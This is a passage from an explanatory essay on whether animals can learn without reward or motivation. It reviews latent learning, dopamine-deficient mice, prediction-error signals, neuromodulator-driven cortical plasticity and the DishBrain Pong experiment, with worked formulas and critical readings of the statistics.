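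Some people would go further and count satisfying curiosity as a reward, as programmers do when they build artificial curiosity into software. But then, whenever an animal learned something without food, a defender of Thorndike could explain away the result by saying that learning was the reward. The claim becomes testable only if someone can vary how much the animal wants to explore while giving it the same input.

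### A tone, a light and food

In sensory preconditioning, the experimenter plays a tone to an animal in a small chamber and then turns on a light, many times, without giving any reward. Next, the experimenter turns on the light without the tone and then delivers food, repeating this until the animal goes to the food cup whenever it sees the light. Finally, the experimenter plays the tone alone. The animal goes to the food cup, even though food has never followed the tone.

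Animals in a control group get the same number of tones and lights in the first stage, but at unrelated times. They respond much less to the tone at the end. Both groups were equally hungry, spent equally long in the chamber and went back to their cages in the same way, so the difference must come from the link between tone and light, which the first group learned when neither had any particular value. The animals also did not have to go anywhere to learn this link, so differences in exploration are a less likely explanation than in a maze.

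Researchers disagree about how the tone affects behaviour. During the test, the animal may connect the tone to the light and then the light to food. Alternatively, the light may remind the animal of the tone during the second stage, so that the tone acquires value then. Both explanations require the animal to have linked the tone and the light before the food arrived. Dopamine, a chemical usually associated with reward, appears to help form that link, though.

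In sensory preconditioning, as in the maze result, the animal learns something before it has a reason to act on it. Knowing that the tone predicts the light changes what the animal does only once the light means food. The animal must still be awake and paying some attention during the procedure, and a new sound probably attracts attention because animals tend to find novelty interesting.

### Mice in virtual corridors

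Behaviour alone cannot show where in the brain such learning happens. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) recorded neural activity in the visual cortex of mice before and after learning, with and without reward. Each mouse ran on a ball floating on air, with its head fixed and screens around it showing a corridor four metres long. The walls carried natural textures, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in another. The corridor moved past at a constant speed as long as the mouse ran.

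One group of mice was thirsty and could get water in one of the two corridors. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation in the corridor with water and held back in the other. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods but got no water there, and could drink freely at other times. A third group ran through corridors with plain gratings on the walls, to show the effect of the equipment alone.

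The microscope recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once. For each neuron, Zhong and colleagues measured how differently it responded to the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (½σ₁ + ½σ₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in each corridor, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how much its activity varies. A neuron that averages 5 in the leaf corridor and 4 in the circle corridor, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, has a d′ of 0.5. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 or at most −0.3.

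After learning, many more neurons in the medial visual areas, which lie towards the midline of the brain, were selective. This happened in the rewarded mice (P = 0.007) and the unrewarded mice (P = 0.0003), but not in the mice that had seen gratings. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real change. The primary visual cortex, where most visual information first reaches the cortex, changed little in either the rewarded or the unrewarded mice.

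The researchers then added a corridor made from a different part of the same leaf photograph, with no water in it. The thirsty mice licked there at first and gradually learned to stop. As they did so, more of the medial neurons in their visual cortex came to distinguish the two leaf patterns. The same change occurred in the unrewarded mice, even though they got no water with either pattern.

One signal appeared only with reward. In the anterior visual areas, nearer the front of the brain, a group of neurons became active in the corridor with water and went quiet when the water arrived. Their activity started to rise several seconds before the first lick. In the new leaf corridor, it was higher on trials when the mouse licked, so it tracked what the mouse expected more closely than what it saw. It also faded as the mice learned that this corridor had no water. The share of such neurons rose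 in the rewarded mice (P = 0.007) but not in the unrewarded ones (P = 0.71). Zhong and colleagues also describe ordinary selectivity for the textures as changing in the anterior areas only with reward, but their statistics show a change there in the unrewarded mice as well (P = 0.02).

If unrewarded experience prepares the cortex, it should also help a mouse learn a task later, much as training on plain text prepares a language model for other work. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 23 more mice. Eleven spent ten days running through the natural corridors without reward, seven did the same with gratings, and five did neither. All of them then trained for five days with water in one corridor. On the second day, the first on which they had to lick to get water, only the mice that already knew the textures could tell the two corridors apart. One of these mice stopped licking in the wrong corridor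 after about ten trials. By the fifth day all three groups did well, so the earlier experience had sped up learning but did not improve the final result.

| Groups compared | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural textures and no experience | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Natural textures and gratings | 0.54 | 0.035 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Gratings and no experience | 0.008 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

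These P values from Zhong and colleagues make the behavioural result look weaker than the neural one. Only the comparison with gratings isolates knowledge of the textures, and its P value was below the usual threshold of 0.05 on just one day out of five. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The mice that had seen gratings also differed from the inexperienced mice on the first day, so some of the early advantage may have come from familiarity with the equipment. The effect is in the direction expected from the neural changes, but a test with larger groups would be useful.

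The study answers the objection about hunger better than Tolman and Honzik could. The unrewarded mice in the recordings were not short of water, yet their medial areas changed as much as those of the thirsty mice. The behavioural test is weaker evidence on this point because its mice had restricted water for the five days before training, so they were probably thirsty during the later part of their unrewarded running.

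The mice still had to run to keep the corridor moving. During this period, the researchers removed the running wheels from the cages, partly in the hope that the mice would run more on the ball. Every group therefore had some motivation to move. The mice also had intact subcortical systems, including their neuromodulators, so the study shows that the cortex can learn without water rewards, but not that it can learn by itself.

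The study also doesn't show that the cortex learned by prediction. "Unsupervised" means only that the learner receives no labels or rewards, and Zhong and colleagues leave the learning rule for later research. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) compared the mouse visual cortex with artificial networks trained in different ways. Networks trained by contrastive learning matched the cortex better than those trained by other unsupervised methods, and much better than those trained with labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to represent different views of the same image similarly and different images differently. This result supports learning without reward, but contrastive learning doesn't have to involve predicting the next input, which is how Hawkins thinks the cortex learns.

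### From a model to a choice

Tolman later argued that rats build "cognitive maps" of their surroundings. The Thousand Brains Project similarly compares his rats to a person who can still walk around a room after someone has moved an office chair. The evidence for maps this flexible is weaker than the evidence for latent learning. In the 1940s, Tolman and two colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked that path and offered 18 others. Ormrod reports that by far the most popular choice pointed towards the food. But a lamp behind the food was the only light in the room, so the rats may have headed for the lamp instead. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of later attempts, finds that the experiment replicates poorly and offers little evidence that rats take shortcuts.

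Latent learning does not need a map of that kind. The model that Menezes and colleagues used stores something simpler, called a successor representation. For each position and possible move, it records how often the animal should expect to visit every other position afterwards, with later visits counting for less. It learns these numbers from experience without using reward. To decide what a move is worth, it multiplies each expected visit by the reward at that position and adds up the results:

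Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) R(s′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of making move a at position s, M(s, s′, a) is the expected number of discounted visits to position s′, and R(s′) is the reward there. Suppose a left turn leads through a passage to the goal box, and a right turn leads into a blind alley, from which the rat returns and then turns left. If each extra step reduces the weight of a visit by a tenth, M for the goal box is 0.9 after a left turn and about 0.73 after a right turn.

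While the box is empty, R is zero everywhere, and both turns have a value of zero. Even if the rat has an accurate model, it has no reason to avoid the blind alley. When food worth 1 appears in the box, the values immediately become 0.9 and 0.73. The rat now has a reason to turn left, without having to relearn the maze. Tolman and Honzik saw the same kind of sudden change on day 12.

Rats and mice learned about their surroundings without the rewards that Thorndike thought necessary, which supports Hawkins's view that forming a model does not require motivation. The evidence also supports his critics' view that motivation affects what an animal chooses to do, because animals with the same knowledge of the maze ran it efficiently or inefficiently depending on what was in the box.

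The two jobs are not completely independent, because the numbers in M depend on where the animal went while it was learning. Menezes and colleagues had to give their simulated rats a rule for moving when every option had a value of zero. With one common version of the rule, the rats made a random move 30% of the time. Simulated rats whose exploration ended at the future food site built a more useful model than those that wandered at random. In real rats, hunger, fear and curiosity can influence where the animal goes, so they can affect what its model contains even when it learns without reward.

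## Mice without dopamine

Tolman's rats learned a maze without finding food in it, but their brains still made dopamine, a neuromodulator that many neuroscientists regard as the brain's reward signal. If learning depends on that signal, removing the food did not remove reward from their learning. Geneticists have since bred mice that cannot make dopamine. On the standard theory of dopamine, these mice should have great trouble learning where to find food.

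### From the juice to the light

The theory uses a method called temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced to psychology in the early 1980s. A learner could wait until the end of a trial to see how much reward it got and then correct its forecasts. But a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later, and by then it would have to work out which turn was the mistake. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by comparing each forecast with the next one. The result of the comparison is the familiar reward prediction error:

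δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

As before, s is the state the learner has just left, s′ is the new one, and γ discounts later rewards. The learner then corrects its old estimate by a fraction of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice with a reward of 1. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so the value of the time before it stays at 0. For simplicity, let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. When the light comes on, the monkey has no juice yet, so the error is 0 + V(light) − 0, which is V(light). When the juice arrives, the monkey expects no more, so the error is 1 + 0 − V(light).

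| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | V(light) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| 5 (no juice) | 0.938 | −0.938 | 0.469 |

On the first trial, the light means nothing to the monkey and the juice is a complete surprise. By the fourth trial, most of the error has moved to the light. On the fifth, the juice doesn't come, so there is a large negative error when it was due, and the light loses half its value.

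In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow much the same pattern. The monkeys had to touch a lever when a small light came on to get juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. The neurons also fired after the juice again if it came half a second earlier or later than usual.

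The theory also explains a puzzling result called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn almost nothing about a sound that the experimenter later adds to the light. The light already predicts the food, so the rat has no error to learn from.

The neurons responded the same way to a piece of apple and a drop of juice, so their signal works like a single number that doesn't specify which reward arrived. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. The formula also requires a value for r, so some other part of the brain has to evaluate the juice before the dopamine neurons can signal an error about it.

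These recordings don't show that animals need dopamine to learn. Rats learning to press a bar for food press it less when given drugs that block dopamine receptors, but they might have learned less or might be less willing to press.

### Mice that starve next to food

Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, created mice whose dopamine neurons cannot make dopamine. They disabled the gene for tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme needed to make dopamine, and restored it in the cells that make noradrenaline, a related chemical. The dopamine neurons and their connections still looked normal, but a few weeks after birth the mice became very inactive and stopped eating. Without treatment they die at about three weeks of age, according to Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues (1999), in *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice*. They starve even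 when they have unlimited tasty food.

An injection of L-dopa, which the missing enzyme normally produces, lets the mice's neurons make dopamine again. Within minutes, the mice become more active and eat more than ordinary mice. *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* (Palmiter, 2008) reports that the effect lasts about ten hours. Daily injections keep the mice alive, and experimenters can test the same animal with and without dopamine.

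*Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that three days after their last injection, the mice still began to eat about as often as ordinary mice, although they ate less. The researchers conclude that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat. They had to provide a soft gel because the mice have difficulty with hard pellets, so trouble with movement may partly explain why mice without dopamine starve.

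### A fork in a maze

In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) tested whether mice without dopamine could learn the way to food. These mice hardly move, so they would fail in a maze even if they could learn. The researchers therefore gave some of them caffeine, which makes them move and eat without restoring their dopamine. Other mice got L-dopa or a saline injection. The maze was T-shaped, with food in one arm, so each mouse faced much the same choice as the animal at the fork.

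The mice given L-dopa did about as well as ordinary mice. The mice on caffeine walked through the maze but chose between the arms at random. When they entered the correct arm, they ate all the food there, although they took about three times as long to approach it as the mice on L-dopa.

The experimenters then gave L-dopa to the mice that had trained on caffeine. On the first day with dopamine, these mice chose the arm with food more often than the other arm. If they had learned nothing on caffeine, they should have started at chance and improved gradually. Robinson and colleagues infer that the mice had learned without dopamine where the food was, but hadn't acted on what they had learned. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary in the same journal, agrees that reward learning does not need dopamine, at least in mutant mice on caffeine.

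This result is hard to explain with temporal-difference learning alone. If dopamine carries δ, then V for the correct arm should stay at 0 throughout training without dopamine. Restoring dopamine would let V start rising, but the mice would need more trials before they preferred that arm. If they had instead stored the food's location, they could use it as soon as something made them act on it. The clearest evidence for this would be a preference on the first run with dopamine, because on later runs the mice could have learned from food they found after dopamine was restored.

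The mice given caffeine also showed that an animal can start to act without choosing between outcomes. They moved, ate the food when they found it, and apparently knew where it was, but this knowledge did not affect which way they turned. This suggests that, besides predicting the food and valuing it, a brain needs something that makes the value of the food at the end of the arm affect the choice at the junction. Prediction and value alone had seemed enough at the imaginary fork.

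### What the caffeine might have done

The main weakness of the experiment is that caffeine might partly replace dopamine. Caffeine blocks receptors for a chemical called adenosine. One type of adenosine receptor is common on certain neurons in the striatum, a large part of the basal ganglia that includes the nucleus accumbens. These neurons also have dopamine receptors, so caffeine could have some of dopamine's effects on them.

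However, caffeine is unlikely to reproduce the brief bursts of firing seen in the neurons of Schultz's monkeys. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) make this point about their own use of the drug in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*. An injection before a training session can't mark the moment when a mouse finds food. So the maze result is fairly good evidence that a mouse can learn where food is without a precisely timed dopamine signal. It is weaker evidence that the mouse could learn without dopamine's steadier influence on the striatum, because caffeine may have had a similar effect.

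Experiments without caffeine support the same conclusion. *Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice* (Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter, 2005) reports that dopamine-deficient mice learned to prefer a compartment where they had received morphine. Morphine is a powerful drug with its own effects, so this result has a similar problem. *Synaptotagmin-1-dependent phasic axonal dopamine release is dispensable for basic motor behaviors* describes mice that can make dopamine but release far less of it in bursts. They learned as quickly as ordinary mice to poke their noses into a hole for food, and kept a stable weight even though they had to earn all their food this way. These mice still had some dopamine, but they needed no stimulant to move.

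Another complication is that dopamine-deficient mice need L-dopa every day to survive. Dopamine therefore returned to their brains between training sessions, when it might have helped them retain what they had learned earlier in the day.

### Which lever pays

The same laboratory got a different result when it replaced the maze with two levers. Robinson and colleagues gave ten dopamine-deficient mice L-dopa and taught them to press either lever for food. They then changed the rules so that only the lever under a blinking light delivered a pellet, and pressing the other switched off both levers for 20 seconds. Five of the mice trained on L-dopa for 12 days and gradually pressed the correct lever more, while the other five trained on caffeine and developed no preference.

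As in the maze experiment, the caffeine group then got L-dopa. This time the mice learned gradually, as if the task were largely new to them, rather than strongly preferring the correct lever from the start. They improved faster than the L-dopa group had, so they may have learned something while on caffeine, but the researchers conclude that dopamine is necessary for learning this task.

One possible explanation is that learning the result of an action requires dopamine and learning the location of food does not. The researchers also suggest that the delay between pressing the lever and finding the food may have been too long for the mice on caffeine to connect the two. After earning a pellet, the mice on L-dopa collected it within about five seconds. The mice on caffeine wandered around the chamber before they came across it, and they took longer and longer as the days went by.

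If that is right, the mice failed because their lack of motivation gave them worse experience to learn from, which could happen even if learning itself needs no motivation. A mouse can learn what the lever does more easily if it collects the food immediately after pressing than if it wanders off first. In a maze, a slow mouse can still learn where the food is, because the food stays in the same place.

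Caffeine could also have interfered more directly, by making the mice anxious or more inclined to explore, and each group had only five mice. But the researchers also used a virus to restore dopamine in 13 mice, mainly in the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum. This was enough to make them as good as ordinary mice at learning which lever gave a reward. In further tests, some of them worked as hard as ordinary mice for food, even when they had to press 300 times for six pellets.

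### Liking, wanting and learning

Berridge and the psychologist Terry Robinson (not the Robinson of the mouse experiments) divide reward into liking, wanting and learning. Liking is the immediate pleasure of a reward, which researchers can measure in animals from facial reactions to a sweet taste. Wanting, which they call incentive salience, makes a reward or a cue for it attractive enough to pursue. Learning is knowing which cues and actions lead to the reward. Berridge and Robinson hold that dopamine is necessary for wanting but not for learning which cue goes with which reward.

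In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge agreed until he and his colleagues studied how rats react to tastes. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* explains why the old view also fits addiction badly. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine caused pleasure, addicts should enjoy their drugs more and manage with smaller doses, but this doesn't happen.

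Mice with too much dopamine fit this division well. In *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards*, Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003) tested mice with a mutation that leaves more dopamine between their neurons. These mice set off down a runway towards a sweet reward more quickly than ordinary mice, paused less and turned back less often. But their facial reactions to sugar were no stronger.

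Robinson and her colleagues also concluded that mice with no dopamine can like rewards and learn about them but don't seek them properly. The evidence on learning is reasonably good for the maze and poor for the levers. The evidence on liking is weaker, since it rests on the mice eating the food they found, and caffeine makes these mice eat. Correa, SanMiguel and colleagues (2018) found in *Caffeine Modulates Food Intake Depending on the Context* that high doses can do the same to ordinary mice offered sugar in familiar surroundings. The mice's facial reactions to food would be a better test of liking than whether they eat it.

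The loss of wanting also seems to be a matter of degree. The mice that still began to eat three days after their last injection had food within easy reach in their cages, whereas the mice in the maze had to find it. Dopamine may matter more for getting food than for starting to eat it. Human patients can lose the drive to act in a similar way.

Motivation here largely means wanting in this sense. The maze mice therefore support the view that an animal can form at least a simple world model without wanting what is in it. But the model alone is of little use to the mouse, which starves if untreated.

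### Errors about things that don't matter

Recent experiments have also complicated the standard theory by finding dopamine signals where there is no reward to predict. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and part of the dorsal striatum of 14 rats during sensory preconditioning, the procedure with the tone and the light. Before any food appeared, the rats were presented with cue A followed by cue B, and cue C followed by cue D.

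At first, every cue produced a peak of dopamine. The peaks shrank as the cues became familiar, and they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they couldn't. A response to novelty might explain the overall decline, but it doesn't explain the difference, because all four cues were equally familiar.

The researchers then changed the order for five other rats, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once, although the rats had heard or seen these cues many times. With six more rats, they swapped the partners, so that A led to D and C led to B. The responses to B and D also increased, but more slowly. A cue still came before each of them, but not the usual one, so the dopamine signal depended on which particular cue the rat expected.

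This looks like the plain prediction error x − x̂, which has no term for reward. The match is loose, because a peak of dopamine can't specify how the input differed from the prediction. In the next stage, when B led to food, the same parts of the striatum also showed ordinary reward prediction errors. Costa and colleagues conclude that dopamine is a general teaching signal. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) had already reviewed such theories, including the idea that dopamine tracks the size of an error regardless of whether things turned out better or worse than expected.

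A defender of the standard theory could say that any new cue has some value because it might carry useful information. Costa and colleagues reply that the response to A and C should then have grown during training, as the response to a cue for food does, but it fell. They also cite evidence that animals will not work for cues trained in this way. These are good replies, but they don't rule out a small value that fades as the cue becomes familiar.

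Recordings alone can't show that the dopamine signal causes learning. Costa and colleagues cite earlier experiments using optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, in which dopamine activity was both necessary and sufficient for learning that one neutral cue predicts another. Among their own control rats, those whose dopamine response to predicted cues had fallen most were later best at telling A from C. In the final test, however, these rats went to the food port more for A, which they had linked to food through B, even though their dopamine responses to A and C were about the same.

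These findings are hard to reconcile with the maze experiment. If dopamine is necessary for linking two neutral cues, it is odd that mice without it could link a place with food. Different kinds of learning may depend on dopamine to different degrees, as Robinson and her colleagues suggest. A brain that has dopamine for only part of each day might also come to rely on other signals, while a normal brain that suddenly loses its dopamine signal during a task has no time to adapt.

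### Learning to repeat an action

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal that seems not to depend on reward at all. Mice heard a mixture of tones and had to go to a port on one side if most were high and on the other side if most were low. They got water for a correct choice. The researchers recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part.

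Dopamine there rose when a mouse turned towards the opposite side of its body from the recording site, and hardly responded to the water. The researchers interpret it as an action prediction error, the difference between the action that the animal takes and how far it was predictable in that situation. In a simple version, the error is

a − P(a | s)

where a is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and P(a | s) is how likely that action was in situation s. If a mouse has turned left after half of the low sounds it has heard, another left turn gives an error of 0.5. If it has turned left after 95% of them, the error is only 0.05. The formula has no r in it.

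The signal behaved as this formula predicts. It shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in how the mice moved. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise and the mice made the usual turn. Giving the mice more or less water than they expected did not significantly change it. When the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail as the mice made a choice, the mice became more likely to make that choice again after similar sounds. Stimulation after the choice did not have this effect, and the mice neither sought nor avoided places where they received stimulation.

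Mice that had lost the dopamine neurons leading to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly than intact mice and never became as accurate. So a signal that doesn't represent value contributes to learning, but a computer model by Greenstreet and colleagues suggests that mice couldn't learn this task from it alone. A simulated mouse with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random, because its first choices were random and it learned to repeat them. A simulated mouse with only reward prediction errors learned the task, and one with both learned it faster.

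In real mice, the tail of the striatum began to affect choices only once the animals were choosing correctly about 65% of the time. The researchers think that reward first teaches a mouse which way to turn, and that the value-free system then stores the turn as a habit. In the corresponding part of the monkey brain, such habits can last for more than 100 days without reinforcement. Although the system's teaching signal contains no value, the habits it stores reflect the value of what the animal was pursuing when it formed them.

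Researchers still disagree about what dopamine does in the tail of the striatum. Other laboratories have found that it responds to threats, such as a puff of air or a loud noise, and have proposed that it signals errors in predicting danger. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw responses to threats in their mice and suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals.

### Whether dopamine is a "reward system"

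"Reward system" is a fair name for the dopamine neurons that Schultz and his colleagues described, but a poor one for dopamine as a whole, which also responds to neutral cues, movements and threats. The name also encourages people to think of dopamine as pleasure, which the experiments on liking contradict. "Teaching system" would be better for some of these signals but would leave out dopamine's role in wanting. L-dopa, for example, gets a starving mouse to eat within minutes, and it made the maze mice use what they already knew.

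The newer recordings show that a dopamine signal can accompany learning when the animal has nothing to gain. This undermines the argument that all learning needs motivation because it needs dopamine and dopamine is reward. The maze mice also cast doubt on whether all learning needs dopamine. But learning from a value-free signal can still depend on value. In the model by Greenstreet and colleagues, such a signal is useful only because reward has already made some actions more common than others.

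Hawkins could accept most of this. A teaching signal that responds to unexpected input is close to his own account of how the neocortex learns, and an engineer could build one without building hunger or fear. However, the neurons that send this signal are in the midbrain, below the neocortex. If animals need the signal to learn that one neutral cue predicts another, then the neocortex needs subcortical help to form its world model, even when what it learns brings the animal no reward or harm.

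## Auditory cortex and cultured neurons under stimulation

The dopamine experiments on rats and mice measured signals in the striatum, so they don't show how the cortex itself learns. Connections between cortical neurons might change whenever the neurons are active together, or only when a chemical from elsewhere in the brain signals that the moment is important. The first possibility fits Hawkins's view better. To study the question, some researchers have added the chemical signal to the brains of adult animals, and others have grown cortical neurons in a dish, where no other part of the brain can send it.

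### A third factor

The simplest learning rule for a connection has two factors, the activity of the neuron at each end. If both are active together, the connection gets stronger. A three-factor rule multiplies this joint activity by the level of a neuromodulator:

Δw = η × M × e

Here Δw is the change in the connection's strength, η is the learning rate, M is the level of the modulator, and e measures how active the two neurons have recently been together. Suppose η is 0.1, the connection's strength is 0.50, and a tone makes both neurons fire, so that e is 0.8. If M is 1, the strength rises by 0.08 to 0.58. If M is 0, it stays at 0.50 however often the tone plays.

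The rule uses recent activity because the modulator often arrives late. Joint activity leaves a temporary trace at the connection, and the modulator acts on what remains of it. If the trace has faded from 0.8 to 0.2 by the time M reaches 1, the connection strengthens by only 0.02.

When M stands for a reward prediction error, it can be negative, and then it weakens the connections that led to a worse-than-expected result. When M stands for the amount of acetylcholine, it can't fall below zero, so it controls how much the connections change but doesn't indicate whether the result was good or bad. A painful shock could therefore enable these changes as easily as food could.

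M could also be low but not zero. With an M of 0.1, each tone would add 0.008, so it would take ten tones to produce the change that one produces with an M of 1. An experimenter who stopped too early might conclude that the cortex can't learn without the modulator, when it only learns slowly.

### Pairing a tone with acetylcholine

The auditory cortex contains a map of pitch, in which neighbouring patches respond best to neighbouring frequencies. Its main source of acetylcholine is the nucleus basalis, a forebrain structure below the cortex. In an experiment published in 1998, Michael Kilgard and Michael Merzenich repeatedly played a tone to rats while stimulating the nucleus basalis with an electrode. The rats didn't have to do anything when they heard it. *Beyond traditional approaches to understanding the functional role of neuromodulators* reports that after 20 to 25 days, with hundreds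 of pairings a day, the map had a "massive over-representation" of that frequency. The effect depended on the sound used. According to *Advice for translational neuroscience*, pairing low sounds with the stimulation increased the number of neurons that responded to low sounds.

In experiments on single neurons, pairing a tone with stimulation of the nucleus basalis retuned neurons towards that tone, but not when the researchers also gave a drug that blocks one of the main types of acetylcholine receptor. The animals given the drug heard the tone too, so repeating the tone was not enough to retune the neurons when acetylcholine could not act on these receptors.

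The pairing also retuned neurons in anaesthetised animals. An unconscious animal has no hunger, curiosity or fear that could guide its learning, yet its cortex changed as if the tone had been important. So the chemical can have this effect without the motivational state that normally accompanies it. In ordinary life, though, the signal seems linked to what happens to the animal. Robert, Kimchi and colleagues (2021), in *A functional topography within the cholinergic basal forebrain*, studied how these neurons in mice encode both sensory cues and the outcomes that reinforce behaviour.

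Other neuromodulators can change the cortex in a similar way. Bao, Chan and Merzenich reported in 2001 that a tone paired with stimulation of dopamine neurons in the midbrain also came to occupy more of the auditory cortex, while nearby frequencies came to occupy less. *Frequency Specific Optogenetic Stimulation of the Locus Coeruleus Induces Task-Relevant Plasticity* found that stimulating the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline, was enough to produce task-relevant changes in the motor cortex, and that an intermediate rate of stimulation worked better than slower or faster rates.

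These experiments show that extra neuromodulator is sufficient to change the cortex, but testing whether it is necessary requires removing it. Nodal, Leach and colleagues (2024), in *Neural processing in the primary auditory cortex following cholinergic lesions*, reduced the acetylcholine supply to the cortex of ferrets. The ferrets' cortical neurons kept their normal tuning to frequency, at least under anaesthesia, but the animals were worse at locating brief sounds and couldn't adapt when one ear was blocked. To adapt, a ferret has to relearn how sounds at its two ears correspond to places in the room. This suggests that an adult needs acetylcholine more to revise what its cortex has learned than to keep it, though the ferrets might also have failed because they paid less attention.

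### What the adult maps leave open

A larger patch of cortex does not always mean that the animal has learned anything useful. *Cortical encoding of pitch* describes animals that were trained to tell frequencies apart. Their patch of cortex for the practised frequency grew to as much as nine times its size in untrained animals. But in another study, cats given similar training showed no such change. When researchers enlarged a patch in rats by stimulating the cortex, the rats became no better at telling the frequencies apart.

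It is also unclear how much an adult cortex can learn from sounds that nothing marks as important. *Regulation of auditory plasticity during critical periods and following hearing loss* summarises the common view that learning changes adult pitch maps only when arousal or attention releases neuromodulators at the right moment. The unrewarded mice in the virtual corridors seem to contradict this, since their visual cortex changed as much as that of the mice working for water. However, their nucleus basalis was intact, and the new surroundings may have been enough to activate it. The common view and the mouse result are compatible if the cortex needs a signal that something is worth attention, but not a reward.

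Age also matters, because the cortex goes through critical periods early in life, when experience reshapes it easily. Stimulating the nucleus basalis may partly restore that condition in an adult. If so, a young cortex might learn from passive experience when an older one would not.

### Pong in a dish

Cultured neurons allow a more drastic test because they can be studied without the rest of the brain. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) grew cortical neurons, some from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes. They connected the neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong and called the system DishBrain.

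Eight electrodes delivered information about the ball. The ball's position determined which electrode was active, and the rate of stimulation, between 4 and 40 pulses a second, added detail. The software moved the paddle up if one "motor" region was active and down if another was. The researchers had chosen these regions in advance, so at the start the neurons' activity had no connection with good play.

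After a hit, all the electrodes stimulated the culture together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and the game continued. After a miss, the culture got four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues took the idea for this feedback from Friston's free-energy theory, according to which neurons should come to act in ways that keep their input predictable.

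They compared the first five minutes of each session with the next fifteen. The average rally length, or number of hits before a miss, increased in the mouse cultures (t = 6.15) and in the human ones (t = 10.44). It did not increase in any of the controls, which included chips with no cells, cultures that controlled the paddle without receiving information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. The noise-driven paddle moved more than any other without playing better, so the cultures didn't improve just by moving more.

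A t value measures how clearly a change stands out from the variation between sessions, and it grows with the number of sessions. If each test compared the beginning and end of the same sessions, these values correspond to improvements of very roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. The 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, and sessions with the same culture probably resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The human cultures also started out worse than the mouse cultures and most of the controls, so they had more room to improve. They finished with longer average rallies than every control group, but they beat only the noise-driven paddle on the number of rallies with more than three hits.

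In a second experiment, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback:

| Condition | After a miss | Average rally over time |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Unpredictable stimulation, then a restart | Increased (t = 7.48) |
| Silent | A pause without stimulation, then a restart | No significant increase |
| No feedback | The ball bounced and play continued | No significant increase |

Cultures in the third condition received the ball's position throughout. If exposure to structured input were enough for cortical neurons to learn to play, these cultures should have improved too, but they did not. The neurons learned only when their activity had consequences, and the researchers conclude that information alone is insufficient.

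It is less clear that the cultures learned because they avoided surprise. The feedback for hits and misses differed in length and frequency as well as in predictability, and strong, rapid stimulation can change connections whether or not it is predictable. Kagan and colleagues used the disorder of the neurons' own activity as a rough measure of surprise, and this disorder was higher after a silent pause than after the noise. If their theory is right, silence should have led to at least as much learning, but the silent cultures didn't improve significantly. They reasonably caution that disorder inside a culture need not match the unpredictability of its input, but this also makes the measure poor evidence for the theory.

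Cultured neurons may not be necessary for this sort of improvement. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a paper by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues on a different task, mentions recent work in which a lifeless hydrogel, connected to a Pong game in a similar way, also got better at it. They take this as a reason for careful controls. In DishBrain, however, electrically inactive non-neural cells did not improve, so the neurons' activity does seem to matter in that system.

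### An argument about words

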